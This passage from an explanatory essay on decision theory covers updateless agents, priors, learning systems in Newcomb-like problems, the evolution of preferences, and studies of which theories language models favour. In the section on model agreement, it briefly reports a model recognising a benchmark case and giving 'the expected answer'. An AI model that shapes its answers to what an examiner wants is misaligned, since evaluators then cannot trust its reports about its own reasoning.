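Demski (2024), in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, argues that such interference is hard to avoid. An agent needs a broad prior to learn what kind of world she lives in, and a broad prior includes strange worlds, such as one where lizards admire updating for its own sake and richly reward anyone whose policy is to update. If an agent's prior gave her a 50% chance of ending up there, she would refuse counterfactual muggings on Earth. A commenter pointed out that worlds with the opposite incentive might balance this one. Demski granted that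 the problem may be less widespread than the post had implied, but didn't expect everything to cancel.

Uncertainty about values can have the same effect. In an example from the discussion of Demski's post, an agent thinks rainbows and puppies are equally likely to be the one thing that matters, and she will learn which it is. Filling her world with the right thing is worth 100 if it is rainbows and 90 if it is puppies. If only her actual world counts, her best policy is to make whichever one she learns matters, which is worth 95 on average. But suppose whichever thing matters also matters in the possible world where she learns the opposite. Making rainbows in both worlds is then worth 200 if rainbows matter and nothing if puppies do, or 100 on average. She therefore makes rainbows even after learning that puppies matter.

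### Priors about other people

Agents can also disagree in this way about less exotic possibilities. In *Open-minded updatelessness*, Macé, Clifton and Kollin use the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. Alice gets 0 if only the other driver swerves, −1 if only she does, and −10 if they crash. The other driver may be a normal one, who can predict Alice's policy and will swerve if her policy is never to swerve, or a crazy one, who never swerves.

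If Alice's policy is never to swerve, she crashes only if the other driver is crazy, so her expected payoff is −10 times her prior probability that he is. If her policy is to swerve whenever he doesn't, a normal driver will take advantage of this by not swerving, so she gets −1 whether he is normal or crazy. She therefore never swerves if her prior is 5%, but swerves whenever he doesn't if it is 20%.

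If Alice has the lower prior, she may then see the other car coming straight at her. A normal driver would have predicted her policy and swerved, so she can be certain this one is crazy. She still drives on, because her policy was the better one given her prior, and she crashes.

Macé and colleagues propose a partial remedy for an agent whose prior left out a possibility. When she thinks of it, she works out what prior she should have had and switches to the policy that is best under that prior. If Alice had never thought of crazy drivers, this would bring her closer to someone who had. It also gives a normal driver a reason to drive straight at her, to make her think of crazy drivers and swerve.

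How much closer she comes depends on the new prior, and Macé and colleagues leave open how she should set it. She could assign 50% to each of the two kinds of driver. If she instead considers how drivers come to be crazy, she may assign the crazy kind a much lower probability.

Demski would go further and treat the prior as something to learn about. If we had narrowed our own prior down to two candidates, we would want to find out which one was right rather than keep a compromise between them forever. Demski argues that this requires a standard for priors other than accuracy, since a coin lands one way or the other and a prior of 50% is never exactly accurate. A commenter on the post likewise thought that working out what our priors should be is a task for philosophy, and doubted that they are purely subjective. If there is a correct prior and reflective agents can find it, they may all come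 to make the same choices, but they would then have to converge on a prior as well as a decision theory.

### Uncertainty about mathematics

A prior is harder to choose when the uncertainty is about mathematics. *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* replaces the coin with the millionth digit of pi. The agent hasn't calculated the digit and thinks odd and even are equally likely. The predictor asks her for $100 if the digit is even and, if it is odd, gives her $10,000 provided she would have paid had it been even.

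Suppose she must now write a program that will face this offer later, with enough computing power to find the digit. She makes the program pay, because that amounts to accepting a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even. The program then has to pay even after it has proved that the digit is even, which means that winning the $10,000 was mathematically impossible. *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* asks whether an ideally rational person would still pay if the predictor replaced the digit of pi with something as obvious as the number 0.

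One commenter on the post about the digit of pi doubted that the problem makes sense. If the digit is odd, the predictor has to work out what the agent would do after proving that the digit is even, but no correct proof could show that. Another participant suggested that the predictor use whichever conclusion about the agent has the shorter proof. That would give the predictor a definite answer, but the agent still wouldn't know what probability she should have assigned to an odd digit.

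*Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* suggests that the program should inherit a "logical prior" from creators who couldn't calculate the digit. It would use this prior for counterfactual offers but calculate the digit for ordinary bets. Its choices would then depend on what its creators happened to know. Two agents could agree about every coin and want the same things, but choose differently because one calculated the digit the day before she fixed her policy and the other the day after. The first would refuse to pay and the second would pay. The choices of updateless agents would depend on timing, as a CDT agent's successor depends on when the agent rewrites itself.

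Asking what prior an ideal reasoner would have doesn't remove this dependence, because an ideal reasoner would already know the digit. *Two Types of Updatelessness* acknowledges that the "real prior" is confusing in such cases, and expresses more confidence in updateless choices that are good however the probabilities shift. Paying in a counterfactual mugging is not such a choice, because it is a bad policy when p is below 1/101.

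### Caring about oneself

In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (2023), Wei Dai suggests that the thinking behind UDT has uncovered new problems without solving them, and is no longer sure that the theory is on the right track. Some of the problems concern mixed populations and races to make commitments first. Another is that UDT assumes an agent can read her own source code and work out mathematically whose choices are linked to hers, which humans can't do. It is also unclear how to define what would follow from a choice the agent won't make.

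Other problems on the list concern values. An indexical value refers to the agent's own place in the world. Wanting *myself* to be happy is indexical, but wanting Alice to be happy is not. Wei Dai says that indexical values are not reflectively consistent, meaning that an agent who has them will want to change herself.

A comment on Wei Dai's earlier post *Where do selfish values come from?* describes an egoist who is about to be copied. One of the copies will then choose between one unit of pleasure for itself and two units for the other copy. Beforehand, the egoist thinks she is equally likely to end up as either copy, so she hopes for the generous choice, which gives her one unit on average instead of half a unit. But the copy that chooses will also be an egoist and will take the single unit, so before the copying she has a reason to become some other kind of agent.

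UDT avoids this conflict by having agents rank whole worlds, without reference to which person in the world they are. This doesn't help someone who cares especially about herself. Wei Dai considers several options for her. She could freeze her values by writing a detailed description of herself into them, so that she always cares about that particular person. Or, if she started out caring about everyone and stopped caring about people as her experiences diverged from theirs, she could decide that this narrowing was a mistake and reverse it. If she reversed all of it, she would no longer be selfish. She might also keep her unstable decision theory because she values having one that doesn't feel too alien.

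Three selfish people could notice the same instability in their values and respond differently. One could make her selfishness permanent, another could become an altruist, and the third could leave herself unchanged. Wei Dai thinks an artificial agent would freeze its values, because its current values favour doing so. Humans can also ask whether their current values are a mistake, and Wei Dai does not know what they should conclude.

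### Probabilities that may really be preferences

Halfers and thirders disagree about how confident Sleeping Beauty should be that the coin landed heads. According to Wei Dai, UDT implies that such disagreements are really about preferences.

To see how this could be, suppose that experimenters toss a fair coin and make one copy of an agent if it lands heads and two if it lands tails. The copies wake in identical rooms. Each may pay $0.40 for a ticket that is worth $1 if the coin landed heads. An updateless agent considers the policy of buying, using her prior of 50%:

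| What she cares about | Heads | Tails | Expected value of buying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total winnings of all copies | +$0.60 | −$0.80 | −$0.10 |
| Average winnings per copy | +$0.60 | −$0.40 | +$0.10 |

If she cares about the total, she declines the ticket, as would a thirder who valued it at about $0.33. If she cares about the average, she buys it, as would a halfer who valued it at $0.50. She can decide without asking how likely heads is now that she is awake. Wei Dai wonders whether this account is right and, if so, where such preferences come from.

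*What is Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory?* argues that once an agent's strategy is fixed, there is a right probability that does not depend on her preferences. Suppose that in the Sleeping Beauty problem, the experimenters always wake Beauty at a random time between eight and nine, and her room has a clock. If she wakes at 8:17, she learns that 8:17 is one of the times when they wake her. This is twice as likely on tails, when they wake her twice, as on heads, when they wake her once, so she should be one-third confident of heads.

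In the comments on the post, its author admits that another method gives one half, and that the only justification for preferring the first method is that it solves an elegant problem. The first method minimises the total penalty for inaccuracy across all of Beauty's awakenings. This total gives double weight to tails, because she wakes twice if the coin lands tails. Averaging the penalties would make one half the best answer. Choosing between the two methods is therefore much like choosing between total and average winnings.

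If Wei Dai is right, halfers and thirders who share an updateless rule and a prior could still bet differently after hearing every argument about probability. They would differ in the way that people who care about total welfare differ from people who care about average welfare.

### What avoiding losses leaves open

Clifton and DiGiovanni argue in *Winning isn't enough* that asking which prior wins gives agents very little guidance in choosing one. People often say that rationality requires avoiding dominated strategies, which are plans certain to turn out worse than some alternative. Arguments from this requirement show at most that an agent should behave *as if* she were maximising expected utility under some prior. They don't show that she must calculate that way, or which prior her behaviour should fit.

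In counterfactual mugging, paying is better if the coin lands heads and refusing is better if it lands tails, so neither policy dominates the other. Agents with priors of 0.5 and 0.005 therefore both pass the test of not choosing a dominated policy.

An agent who has no single prior could do the same. Clifton and DiGiovanni describe a rule under which she keeps a range of probabilities, works out which plans that range permits, and picks one. If her range runs from 0.005 to 0.5, paying is better at one end and refusing is better at the other, so both are permitted. She might pick the plan with the better worst case, or the one that best respects her moral principles, and still never accept a sure loss.

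Judging methods by their results over many trials doesn't settle the matter either. Clifton and DiGiovanni point out that this requires many chances to try again, and some mistakes are permanent. An agent also can't simply trust whatever has worked so far. She needs some reason to think it worked because of something that will still be true next time, and if she cites past successes to support that belief, she needs the same kind of reason to rely on them.

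Clifton and DiGiovanni conclude that agents also need principles they accept on other grounds, such as Occam's razor, which favours simpler hypotheses. They don't assume any such principle is objectively correct, and say that in some sense "probably, anything goes", though people can still reflect on which principles they find most compelling. Clifton and DiGiovanni prefer to suspend judgement when their principles don't settle a question. They acknowledge that this may leave an impartial altruist with no idea what to do about the distant future. Another altruist who insisted on a single precise prior would always have an answer.

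### Valuing a way of choosing

Agents may also care about how they choose. The lizards in Demski's example value updating for its own sake, and Wei Dai's egoist may prefer a decision theory that feels familiar. In Nesov's post, the agent's "ritual of cognition" is the only thing that keeps the predictor from getting her $100, and someone could value that ritual more than the money.

A causalist who expects to face Newcomb's problem, and who could turn herself into a one-boxer before the prediction, would gain $979,000 on average by doing so. If choosing as a causalist is worth $2 million to her, she declines. She ends up with less money, but she has made no mistake about how to get what she wants. An evidentialist equally attached to her own way of choosing would also stay as she was.

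This difference remains even if the agents face only fair problems. If an agent values a way of reasoning, how well things go for her always depends partly on how she reasons, even if nobody else rewards or punishes her for it.

Decision theorists have good reason to be wary of such preferences, because people could use them to excuse almost anything. The professor who paid the dean $60 to end up with her original contract could say she enjoyed switching. Still, some people want to make their own decisions even when an adviser would make better ones, and the updateless rule does not require them to stop wanting this.

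### Whether these are disagreements about decision theory

A defender of convergence can reply that none of these disagreements is about decision theory. The agents with priors of 0.5 and 0.005 follow the same rule but give it different inputs, just as two people who do long division correctly get different answers if they start with different numbers.

This reply seems right for the coin. If the two agents swapped priors, they would swap choices without having to change their rules. The same is true of Alice's prior about crazy drivers, and of someone who cares about average rather than total winnings. These examples count against convergence on verdicts, but not against convergence on a procedure or a criterion.

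The reply works less well for the digit of pi. The agent's prior depends on which calculations she did before fixing her policy, so we can't specify that prior without saying something about how she reasons. The reply fails for the causalist who values choosing as a causalist. If she cared only about money instead, she would accept the rewrite, so her values and her decision rule can't vary independently.

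Even the difference between updating and not updating can be described as a difference in values. An updateless agent multiplies each outcome's prior probability by its utility, and only the product affects her choice. So an agent whose prior for heads is 0.005 would choose like one whose prior is 0.5 if she cared 199 times as much about what happens on heads. *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* describes an updateless agent's prior as her "degrees of caring" about possible worlds.

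Wei Dai describes an agent who follows a version of UDT but stops caring about anyone who hasn't made the same observations. When she sees tails, she stops caring about what would have happened on heads, so she refuses to pay, just as an updating agent would. We could describe her as having an updateless rule and changing values, or an updating rule and constant values. *Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT* asks what could persuade someone who wasn't born updateless to act as UDT recommends when doing so looks bad from her current perspective. If Dai's agent doesn't care about what would have happened on heads, it is hard to see what argument about decision theory could persuade her to pay.

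## What learning systems converge to

The agents discussed so far start with a decision theory and then keep, revise or replace it. Other agents start without a theory and learn how to choose by trying different acts and repeating those that have the best results. If all such learners ended up with the same rule, agents might reach agreement through experience, even though argument has not produced it.

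### Learning from rewards

Reinforcement learning is the branch of computer science that studies these agents. Its standard theory assumes that an agent's surroundings respond only to what it does. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) drops this assumption, because people may also respond to what they expect an agent to do. One of its examples is a self-driving car that chooses at random each day between careful and aggressive driving. Other drivers can't tell which it has chosen, and it learns that careful days go better because they bring fewer accidents. But once other drivers know that these cars are always careful, they cut in front of them, which makes careful driving much slower.

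In this model, a policy gives the probability of each act, and the reward can depend on the policy as well as on the act. The learner estimates each act's reward and updates that estimate whenever it tries the act. It usually picks the act with the highest estimate, but sometimes tries others in case they are better.

Suppose such a learner faces Newcomb's problem again and again. A full opaque box is worth 10 to it, and the transparent box is worth 5. The predictor knows p, the probability that the learner will one-box, and fills the opaque box with probability p. One-boxing then brings 10p on average and two-boxing brings 10p + 5, so the learner's overall average is

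p × 10p + (1 − p) × (10p + 5) = 5 + 5p

| Probability of one-boxing | Average from one-boxing | Average from two-boxing | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 | 15 | 10 |
| 50% | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| 0% | 0 | 5 | 5 |

A learner that starts by one-boxing almost every time gets about 10 a round. When it tries taking both boxes, it gets about 15, so it begins to two-box more often. The predictor then fills the box less often, and the learner's estimates of both payoffs fall, but two-boxing still looks better by 5. The learner ends up always taking both boxes and getting 5 a round, about half of what it got at the start.

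Bell and colleagues prove that such learners can settle only on a ratifiable policy, under which no other act would do better than the acts the learner takes. The result assumes that the learner comes to choose the act with the highest estimate almost every time, and that its estimates become accurate if its policy settles down. If another act did better, the learner's estimates would eventually reflect this and it would change its policy. In the example, the only ratifiable policy is to take both boxes every time. The result requires the learner to keep experimenting, because one that stopped early could go on one-boxing without ever discovering how much two-boxing paid.

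Whether experience teaches agents to follow CDT in Newcomb's problem depends on how the predictor works. If she reliably foresees the act itself, and not just the probabilities behind it, one-boxing pays far more on average, so agents that learn from experience will come to take one box, although CDT still recommends taking two.

The choice a learner settles on also depends on what it estimates. Bell and colleagues discuss earlier research on learners that estimate the value of whole policies instead of single acts. These learners come to choose the policy with the highest expected value by EDT's standard. In the example, such a learner would compare 10 for always one-boxing with 5 for always two-boxing, and would one-box. Two learners could therefore face the same predictor forever and settle on opposite choices because their designers had one estimate the value of acts and the other the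 value of policies.

### Learners that settle differently or not at all

Even learners with the same design can end up with different policies. Suppose a learner plays a game against an opponent who chooses with the same probabilities as it does. Each gets 2 if both choose A, 1 if both choose B, and nothing if they differ. Always choosing A is ratifiable, and so is always choosing B. A looks better to the learner while it chooses A more than a third of the time, and B looks better while it chooses A less often than that. A learner whose first few tries at A went badly could therefore settle on B and get half as much as it would have by settling on A.

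In other problems, a learner may never settle on a policy. In Death in Damascus, if Death chooses each city with the same probability as the agent, the only ratifiable policy is to go to each city half the time. One common type of learner chooses the option with the highest estimated value whenever it isn't experimenting, so it never gives the two cities equal probability and can't settle.

Another common type of learner is more likely to choose an act the higher the act's estimated value. In simulations of a similar problem, it settled reliably if it reduced its experimenting slowly enough. But Bell and colleagues prove that it almost surely fails to settle in a problem they construct with three acts. The only ratifiable policy in that problem is to choose all three acts equally often, and when the learner gets close to that policy, what it learns moves it away.

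Something similar seems to happen in a version of rock-paper-scissors where a win scores 1, a draw 0 and a loss −10, and the opponent plays each move as often as the agent does. In simulations, learners that usually chose their favourite move kept switching favourites, at longer and longer intervals. Bell and colleagues suspect that these learners never settle, but have not proved it.

### Infra-Bayesian agents

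Infra-Bayesianism is a theory for agents whose surroundings are too complicated for them to describe fully. An infra-Bayesian agent can hold several hypotheses without assigning them probabilities. It chooses the policy with the highest expected reward under that policy's worst-case hypothesis. After an observation, it still considers the rewards it would have received in the possibilities it has ruled out, which makes it somewhat like an updateless agent.

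In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built a small agent of this kind and tested it on Newcomb's problem, with a possible prize of 10 in the opaque box and a certain 1 in the transparent box. If the predictor is right 90% of the time, always one-boxing yields 9 on average and always two-boxing yields 2. The agent one-boxed when the predictor's accuracy was above 55% and two-boxed when it was below that, which is the best policy at these payoffs.

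Aryal and colleagues' agent one-boxed because they had built it to compare policies. They also gave it the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy in advance, so the result is little evidence of what agents would learn. An EDT agent would also have one-boxed.

In another experiment, two agents did have to learn. They chose repeatedly between two options that paid 1 with different probabilities, but in dangerous worlds the option that paid more often could also lose them 1,000. An ordinary Bayesian agent assigned a probability to being in a dangerous world, and an infra-Bayesian agent did not. When 99% of worlds were safe and the Bayesian agent knew this, it typically fell 0.4 points short of the best possible result, while the infra-Bayesian agent fell 39.6 points short. When 99% were dangerous but the Bayesian agent expected only 1% to be, it fell about 610 points short and the infra-Bayesian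 agent about 10. Each agent's performance depended heavily on its starting assumptions.

### Which theory language models favour

Large language models, the systems behind AI chatbots, first learn from enormous amounts of human writing, including arguments about Newcomb's problem. Developers then train them further, partly by reinforcement learning. Researchers have tested how well these models reason about decision theories and which theory their answers favour.

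The strongest models understand the theories very well. In *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) report that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 correctly answered 98% of the capability questions in the DTBench benchmark. According to the research group Epoch AI, there are 407 such questions, and random guessing would get 40% of them right. These questions ask, for example, what CDT recommends in a particular case, and each has a correct answer. Another 130 questions ask about attitudes, such as whether the model itself would recommend one-boxing, and have no objectively correct answers.

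Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5, reports that the company's more capable models agree with EDT more often on the attitude questions, and that a single model also agrees more often when it does more computation before answering. Oesterheld and others had already found the link with capability in 2024, in *A dataset of questions on decision-theoretic reasoning in Newcomb-like problems*, which introduced the questions. A model's general capability predicted its support for EDT in a given case even after they allowed for how well it understood that case. This suggests that weaker models don't support EDT less often just because they are worse at working out what it recommends.

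Some of this may really be support for FDT, since FDT and EDT agree on most of the questions. Anthropic examined 102 responses in which Mythos 5 worked out what FDT or a similar theory would recommend. In 90 of them, it concluded that FDT and EDT agreed, and it always chose their answer over CDT's. In the other 12, it concluded that FDT agreed with CDT against EDT, and it chose FDT's answer 10 times. Anthropic had no expert judgements of what FDT recommends in these cases, so the model may have misjudged some of them.

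An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, fits this pattern less well. Emery Cooper, who had checked the benchmark's questions, looked at 17 where Opus 4.7 did not fully side with EDT. Cooper thinks EDT and FDT give the same answer to 13 of them, so a preference for FDT would not explain those responses.

Cooper left out some questions whose answers are hard to interpret. In an example from the discussion of *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, an AI assistant notices that a program Alice is writing will produce an agent whose behavior fits CDT better than EDT. The question is whether the assistant must warn her. The scoring treats "no" as the CDT answer, but an evidentialist could also think the assistant has no duty to warn Alice.

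### How language models treat similar players

A model that recommends cooperation in a thought experiment may not cooperate when it is one of the players. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) had nine models play a one-off prisoner's dilemma ten times in each condition. In some conditions, they told the model how similar it was to the other player, from 0% to 100%. When they did not mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time.

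Six models never cooperated at a similarity score of 0% and always cooperated at 100%, with most of the change occurring by 60–80%. GPT 5.4 mini defected even at 100%, and tended to reason, as a causal decision theorist would, that it had no control over the other player. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at a score of 80%, but this fell to zero at higher scores.

Kundu and colleagues also found that the reasoning models wrote before choosing nearly always included getting the best result for themselves and seldom mentioned the players' combined payoff. As the similarity score rose, models more often wrote that a similar player would probably make the same choice. This is the EDT argument for cooperating with a twin. Kundu and colleagues formalized it in a model where each player treats the similarity score as the probability that the other would make the same change of strategy.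 In their prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation is the only stable symmetric outcome once that probability is above one half.

An evidentialist should also care where the score comes from. In one test, Kundu and colleagues told the models that it came from comparing random die rolls or coin tosses, which are no evidence of how the other player will choose. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 still cooperated when the score was high. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B generally recognised that the score was meaningless, but when it reached 100%, one still cooperated about 25% of the time and the other 67%. Some models also cooperated less when the score measured differences instead of similarities.

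Under EDT and FDT, matching die rolls are no reason to cooperate. So a model's cooperation with similar players does not show that it consistently follows either theory, even when it explains its choice in evidential terms. Kundu and colleagues used relatively inexpensive models for some of these tests, and more capable ones might be more sensitive to where a score comes from.

### What agreement between models can show

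*Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder* describes an informal survey in which the leading models all took one box in Newcomb's problem, smoked in the Smoking Lesion and gave the thirder answer about Sleeping Beauty. The post suggests that they may have learned these answers from the same writing, including LessWrong's. Kundu and colleagues compared five models' responses on four benchmarks and found similarity scores from 62% to 99%, apart from lower scores on a very difficult test of expert knowledge. Agreement among models this similar is much weaker evidence than agreement among people who worked alone.

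A model may also give the answer it thinks the examiner wants. Anthropic published part of a response by Mythos 5 to a question about XOR Blackmail that didn't name the case. The model works out what each theory recommends, then recognises the case from Yudkowsky and Soares's paper on FDT. It recalls that they favour refusing to pay, and concludes that this is "the expected answer".

The effect of extra computation is harder to explain by shared reading, because a model has the same training however long it reasons. Better reasoning may lead towards EDT or FDT, but longer reasoning also gives a model more opportunity to recall what it has read. At the highest setting, Mythos 5 mentioned FDT in most of its responses. Human specialists have also thought about Newcomb's problem for a long time, and most favour taking both boxes. A better test would use capable models whose training included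 nothing about these debates.

Training can also move a model towards CDT. Anthropic cites an argument that reinforcement learning may do this because it often rewards acts for the results they cause. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* reports this shift in Kimi, a language model from Moonshot AI. In its version of the dilemma, each player gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the cooperator loses 1.

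The post describes a training method in which the model plays several times, and each attempt receives the average score its choice would earn against the other attempts. Suppose two of four attempts cooperate and two defect. Each cooperator meets one cooperator and two defectors and averages −1/3, while each defector meets two cooperators and one defector and averages 4/3. Training therefore encourages defection, although all four attempts would score 1 if they all cooperated and 0 if they all defected. If the trainers instead scored each attempt against an exact copy of itself, cooperating would earn 1 and defecting 0, so training would encourage cooperation.

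## Whether competition would select one decision procedure

A decision procedure becomes more common in a population when agents who follow it get higher payoffs than the rest and so leave more offspring or attract more imitators. If it spreads through offspring, no agent has to learn anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* describes versions of the game in which players with higher payoffs reproduce faster. Such models don't depend on genes, since the same dynamics can represent cultural evolution or social learning (Skyrms 2007).

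A procedure's growth therefore depends on its followers' average payoff. When agents interact, that average depends on whom they meet.

### Cooperation and assortment

Imagine a population with two types of agent. Cooperators pay a cost c to give their partner a benefit b, and defectors do nothing. An agent saves c by defecting whatever her partner does, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. On average, a cooperator gets b × P(partner cooperates | she cooperates) − c, and a defector gets b × P(partner cooperates | she defects). Assortment, the degree to which agents meet their own type more often than chance would bring about, is the difference between the two probabilities:

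r = P(partner cooperates | she cooperates) − P(partner cooperates | she defects)

Subtracting the defector's average from the cooperator's gives rb − c, so cooperation spreads when rb > c. The biologist William Hamilton published this rule in 1964 to explain why animals help their relatives. If b = 3 and c = 1, cooperation spreads when r is above 1/3. When half the population cooperates, the averages are:

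| Assortment | Cooperators who meet a cooperator | Defectors who meet a cooperator | Cooperators' average payoff | Defectors' average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 1/3 | 67% | 33% | 1 | 1 |
| 1/2 (full siblings) | 75% | 25% | 1.25 | 0.75 |

These averages use conditional probabilities, as EDT does. Skyrms (1994), in *Darwin Meets the Logic of Decision*, argues that Richard Jeffrey's version of decision theory is the right framework for evolution when encounters are correlated, and Skyrms (2002) applies it to altruism. An EDT agent who knew the figures in the table and treated her choice as evidence of her own type would cooperate in exactly the cases where cooperators spread. With no assortment, her choice would give her no evidence about her partner, and she would defect, as a CDT agent does.

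A high r does not guarantee that evolution will produce evidentialists. *Hamilton's Rule, Inclusive Fitness Maximization, and the Goal of Individual Behaviour* (Okasha and Martens 2016) considers agents who value their own payoff plus r times their partner's. When such an agent cooperates, she reduces her own payoff by c and causes her partner to gain b, which she values at rb. She therefore cooperates whenever rb > c, even if she follows CDT. Selection acts on what agents do, so it can't favour an evidentialist who cares only about herself over a causalist who cares about her partner in this way.

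The match with these altruistic values can fail when two cooperators achieve more together than the sum of their separate contributions. Suppose b = 3, c = 2 and r = 1/2, and two cooperating partners each get an extra 0.4. If everyone cooperates, each agent gets 1.4. A rare defector meets a cooperator half the time and averages 1.5, so defectors take over. But an agent who valued her partner's payoff half as much as her own would still cooperate, because she would value mutual cooperation at 1.4 + 0.7 = 2.1 and defecting against a cooperator at 3 − 1 = 2.

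Okasha and Martens find a different goal that fits what evolves in both cases. The agent gives weight r to the payoff she would get if her partner acted as she does, and weight 1 − r to the payoff she gets given what her partner actually does. In the example, this makes cooperating worth 1.4 and defecting 1.5. *Extending the range of additivity in using inclusive fitness* replies that the altruistic goal Okasha and Martens reject was never Hamilton's, because that goal counts all the partner's payoff, not just the part the agent causes.

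### Asking what would happen if everyone did the same

Alger and Weibull (2013), in *Homo Moralis*, arrive at the same formula in a more general model. Evolution in their model acts on preferences, which may be selfish, altruistic, spiteful or almost anything else. Agents can't see one another's preferences, but they know how common each type is and choose what is best by their own preferences. Their material payoffs then determine which preferences spread. The preferences that resist invasion have the form

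u(x, y) = (1 − κ) × π(x, y) + κ × π(x, x)

Here π(x, y) is the material payoff from playing x against someone who plays y, and κ is the weight the agent gives to the question "what if everyone did this?" Alger and Weibull show that selection favours a κ equal to the assortment.

If a few newcomers play another strategy z in a population that plays x, each meets another newcomer with probability r and an established agent otherwise. A newcomer's average payoff is therefore (1 − r) × π(z, x) + r × π(z, z). Established agents with κ = r already play the strategy that maximizes this payoff, so newcomers who play anything else can at best do equally well.

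In one of Alger and Weibull's examples, mutual cooperation gives each player 5 and mutual defection gives each 3, while a lone defector gets 7 and a lone cooperator 2. Agents with κ up to 1/4 always defect, and those with κ of at least 2/3 always cooperate. Agents with κ between these values randomise, and those with κ = 1/2 cooperate two-thirds of the time. If the assortment is below 1/4, selection can't remove purely selfish agents, because they defect just as agents with the κ that selection favours do.

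The formula could describe agents who follow different decision theories. An agent with κ = 1/2 might be a causalist who cares partly about acting on rules that everyone could follow, or a selfish evidentialist who thinks there is a 50% chance that her partner will do whatever she does. Alger and Weibull's result therefore supports convergence on behaviour among agents who face the same assortment, but it doesn't establish which criterion those agents would accept. Populations with different assortment would evolve to behave differently.

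Assortment may also change as agents evolve. *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice (2023)* argues that preferences affect who interacts with whom, and that these matches affect which preferences survive. Agents who could choose cooperative partners might raise r for themselves.

### When others can see an agent's preferences

Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya showed in 2007 that when agents meet at random and can't see each other's preferences, evolution leads to play in which nobody could get a higher material payoff by changing only her own strategy. Selfish agents do well under these conditions. They can do worse than others when preferences are visible, because an agent's preferences then affect how other agents treat her.

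Alger (2023), in *Evolutionarily stable preferences*, gives an example in which two people fish in the same lake. Someone who puts in effort x while the other puts in y gets a payoff of (10 − y/2)x − x², so each person's fishing makes the other's less productive. A selfish person maximizes her own payoff, while a spiteful person maximizes her own payoff minus half of the other's, and therefore fishes more.

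| | Effort | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Two selfish people | 4 each | 16 each |
| A selfish person who meets a spiteful one | 3.87 | 14.98 |
| A spiteful person who meets a selfish one | 4.52 | 16.02 |
| Two spiteful people | 4.44 each | 14.81 each |

The selfish person sees that her neighbour is spiteful, expects the neighbour to fish heavily, and cuts back. A few spiteful people can therefore invade a selfish population. By Alger's formula, evolution settles on a milder spite, in which each person subtracts a fifth of the other's payoff. Everyone then gets about 15.6, less than if they were all selfish. In work where one person's effort makes the other's more productive, visible altruism is similarly stable because a partner who sees it works harder.

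How clearly agents can see one another's preferences also matters. Dekel and colleagues found that strategies that are stable when preferences are hidden may become unstable if agents receive a signal that fully reveals an opponent's preferences, even very rarely. *A note on "Evolution of Preferences"* (Pardo 2017) shows that those strategies remain stable if the signal is almost uninformative, however often agents receive it.

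### Updateless agents among CDT agents

Updateless agents cooperate with each other in a prisoner's dilemma if their choices are linked closely enough, as twins' choices are. Wei Dai's *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* lists an open problem about what happens when a few CDT agents live among them and nobody can tell the two kinds apart. The updateless agents in this problem may also follow timeless decision theory, a forerunner of FDT.

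Suppose that agents meet at random and play once. Mutual cooperation pays 3 each and mutual defection 1, while a lone defector gets 5 and a lone cooperator nothing. If a share q of the population is updateless and cooperates:

average for updateless agents = 3q

average for CDT agents = 5q + (1 − q) = 1 + 4q

When two-thirds of agents are updateless, they average a payoff of 2, while CDT agents average about 3.67. CDT agents do better whatever the share of updateless agents, so the CDT share grows.

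This continues until the updateless agents no longer do better by cooperating. Each knows that the others will choose as she does, so she compares 3q, the payoff if they all cooperate, with 1, the payoff if they all defect. The two are equal when q falls to one-third. If the updateless agents then defect, every agent in the population gets 1 and selection stops, leaving one-third of the population updateless and two-thirds following CDT. If chance later pushed the updateless share above one-third, they would start cooperating again and their share would fall.

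The puzzle appears to be a fair problem in which CDT agents come out ahead, because no one in it rewards or punishes a way of reasoning for its own sake. It also weakens the case that every agent would rewrite herself to be updateless. When q is two-thirds, a single CDT agent who did so would start cooperating with strangers, and her average payoff would fall from about 3.67 to about 2. An updateless agent also has no reason to imitate the more successful CDT agents, because she expects that the other updateless agents would make the same change, and they would all then get 1 instead of 2.

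Assortment could reverse the result. With these payoffs, if r is above 1/2, cooperators do better than defectors whatever their share of the population. CDT's advantage thus depends on its followers mixing freely with cooperators.

Defectors can also outcompete updateless agents that recognise them. *Decision Theory Paradox* concerns prisoner's dilemmas with three players. Suppose, for example, that each cooperator gives up 1 point to give 2 points to each of the others. Two timeless agents who meet a known defector get 1 point each if they both cooperate and nothing if they both defect, so they cooperate. The defector then gets 4 points. Two "cliquebots", which cooperate only when both other players are cliquebots, would defect, and the defector would get nothing.

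Commenters disagreed about whether the timeless agents are making a mistake. One argued that these agents maximise their number of descendants, so nobody should criticise them for not maximising their share of the population. Another replied that agents who cared about their descendants in the long run would want them to have more cooperative partners, so they would refuse to help a defector. The two policies serve different goals, and competition favours the one that increases a type's share of the population, even if its followers would prefer the larger payoff now.

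### Agents that can read each other's code

CDT agents can cooperate in a one-off prisoner's dilemma if they choose programs to play for them and each program can read the other's code. One suitable program cooperates if the other program is an exact copy of it, and otherwise defects. If one player submits this program, the other gets a payoff of 3 by submitting it too and at most 1 by submitting anything else. Neither player gains by switching, so the pair of programs is a Nash equilibrium, which game theorists call a program equilibrium.

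A CDT agent has an ordinary causal reason to submit the program, because her choice affects what the other program reads. So when code is visible, CDT and updateless agents can reach the same result by different reasoning.

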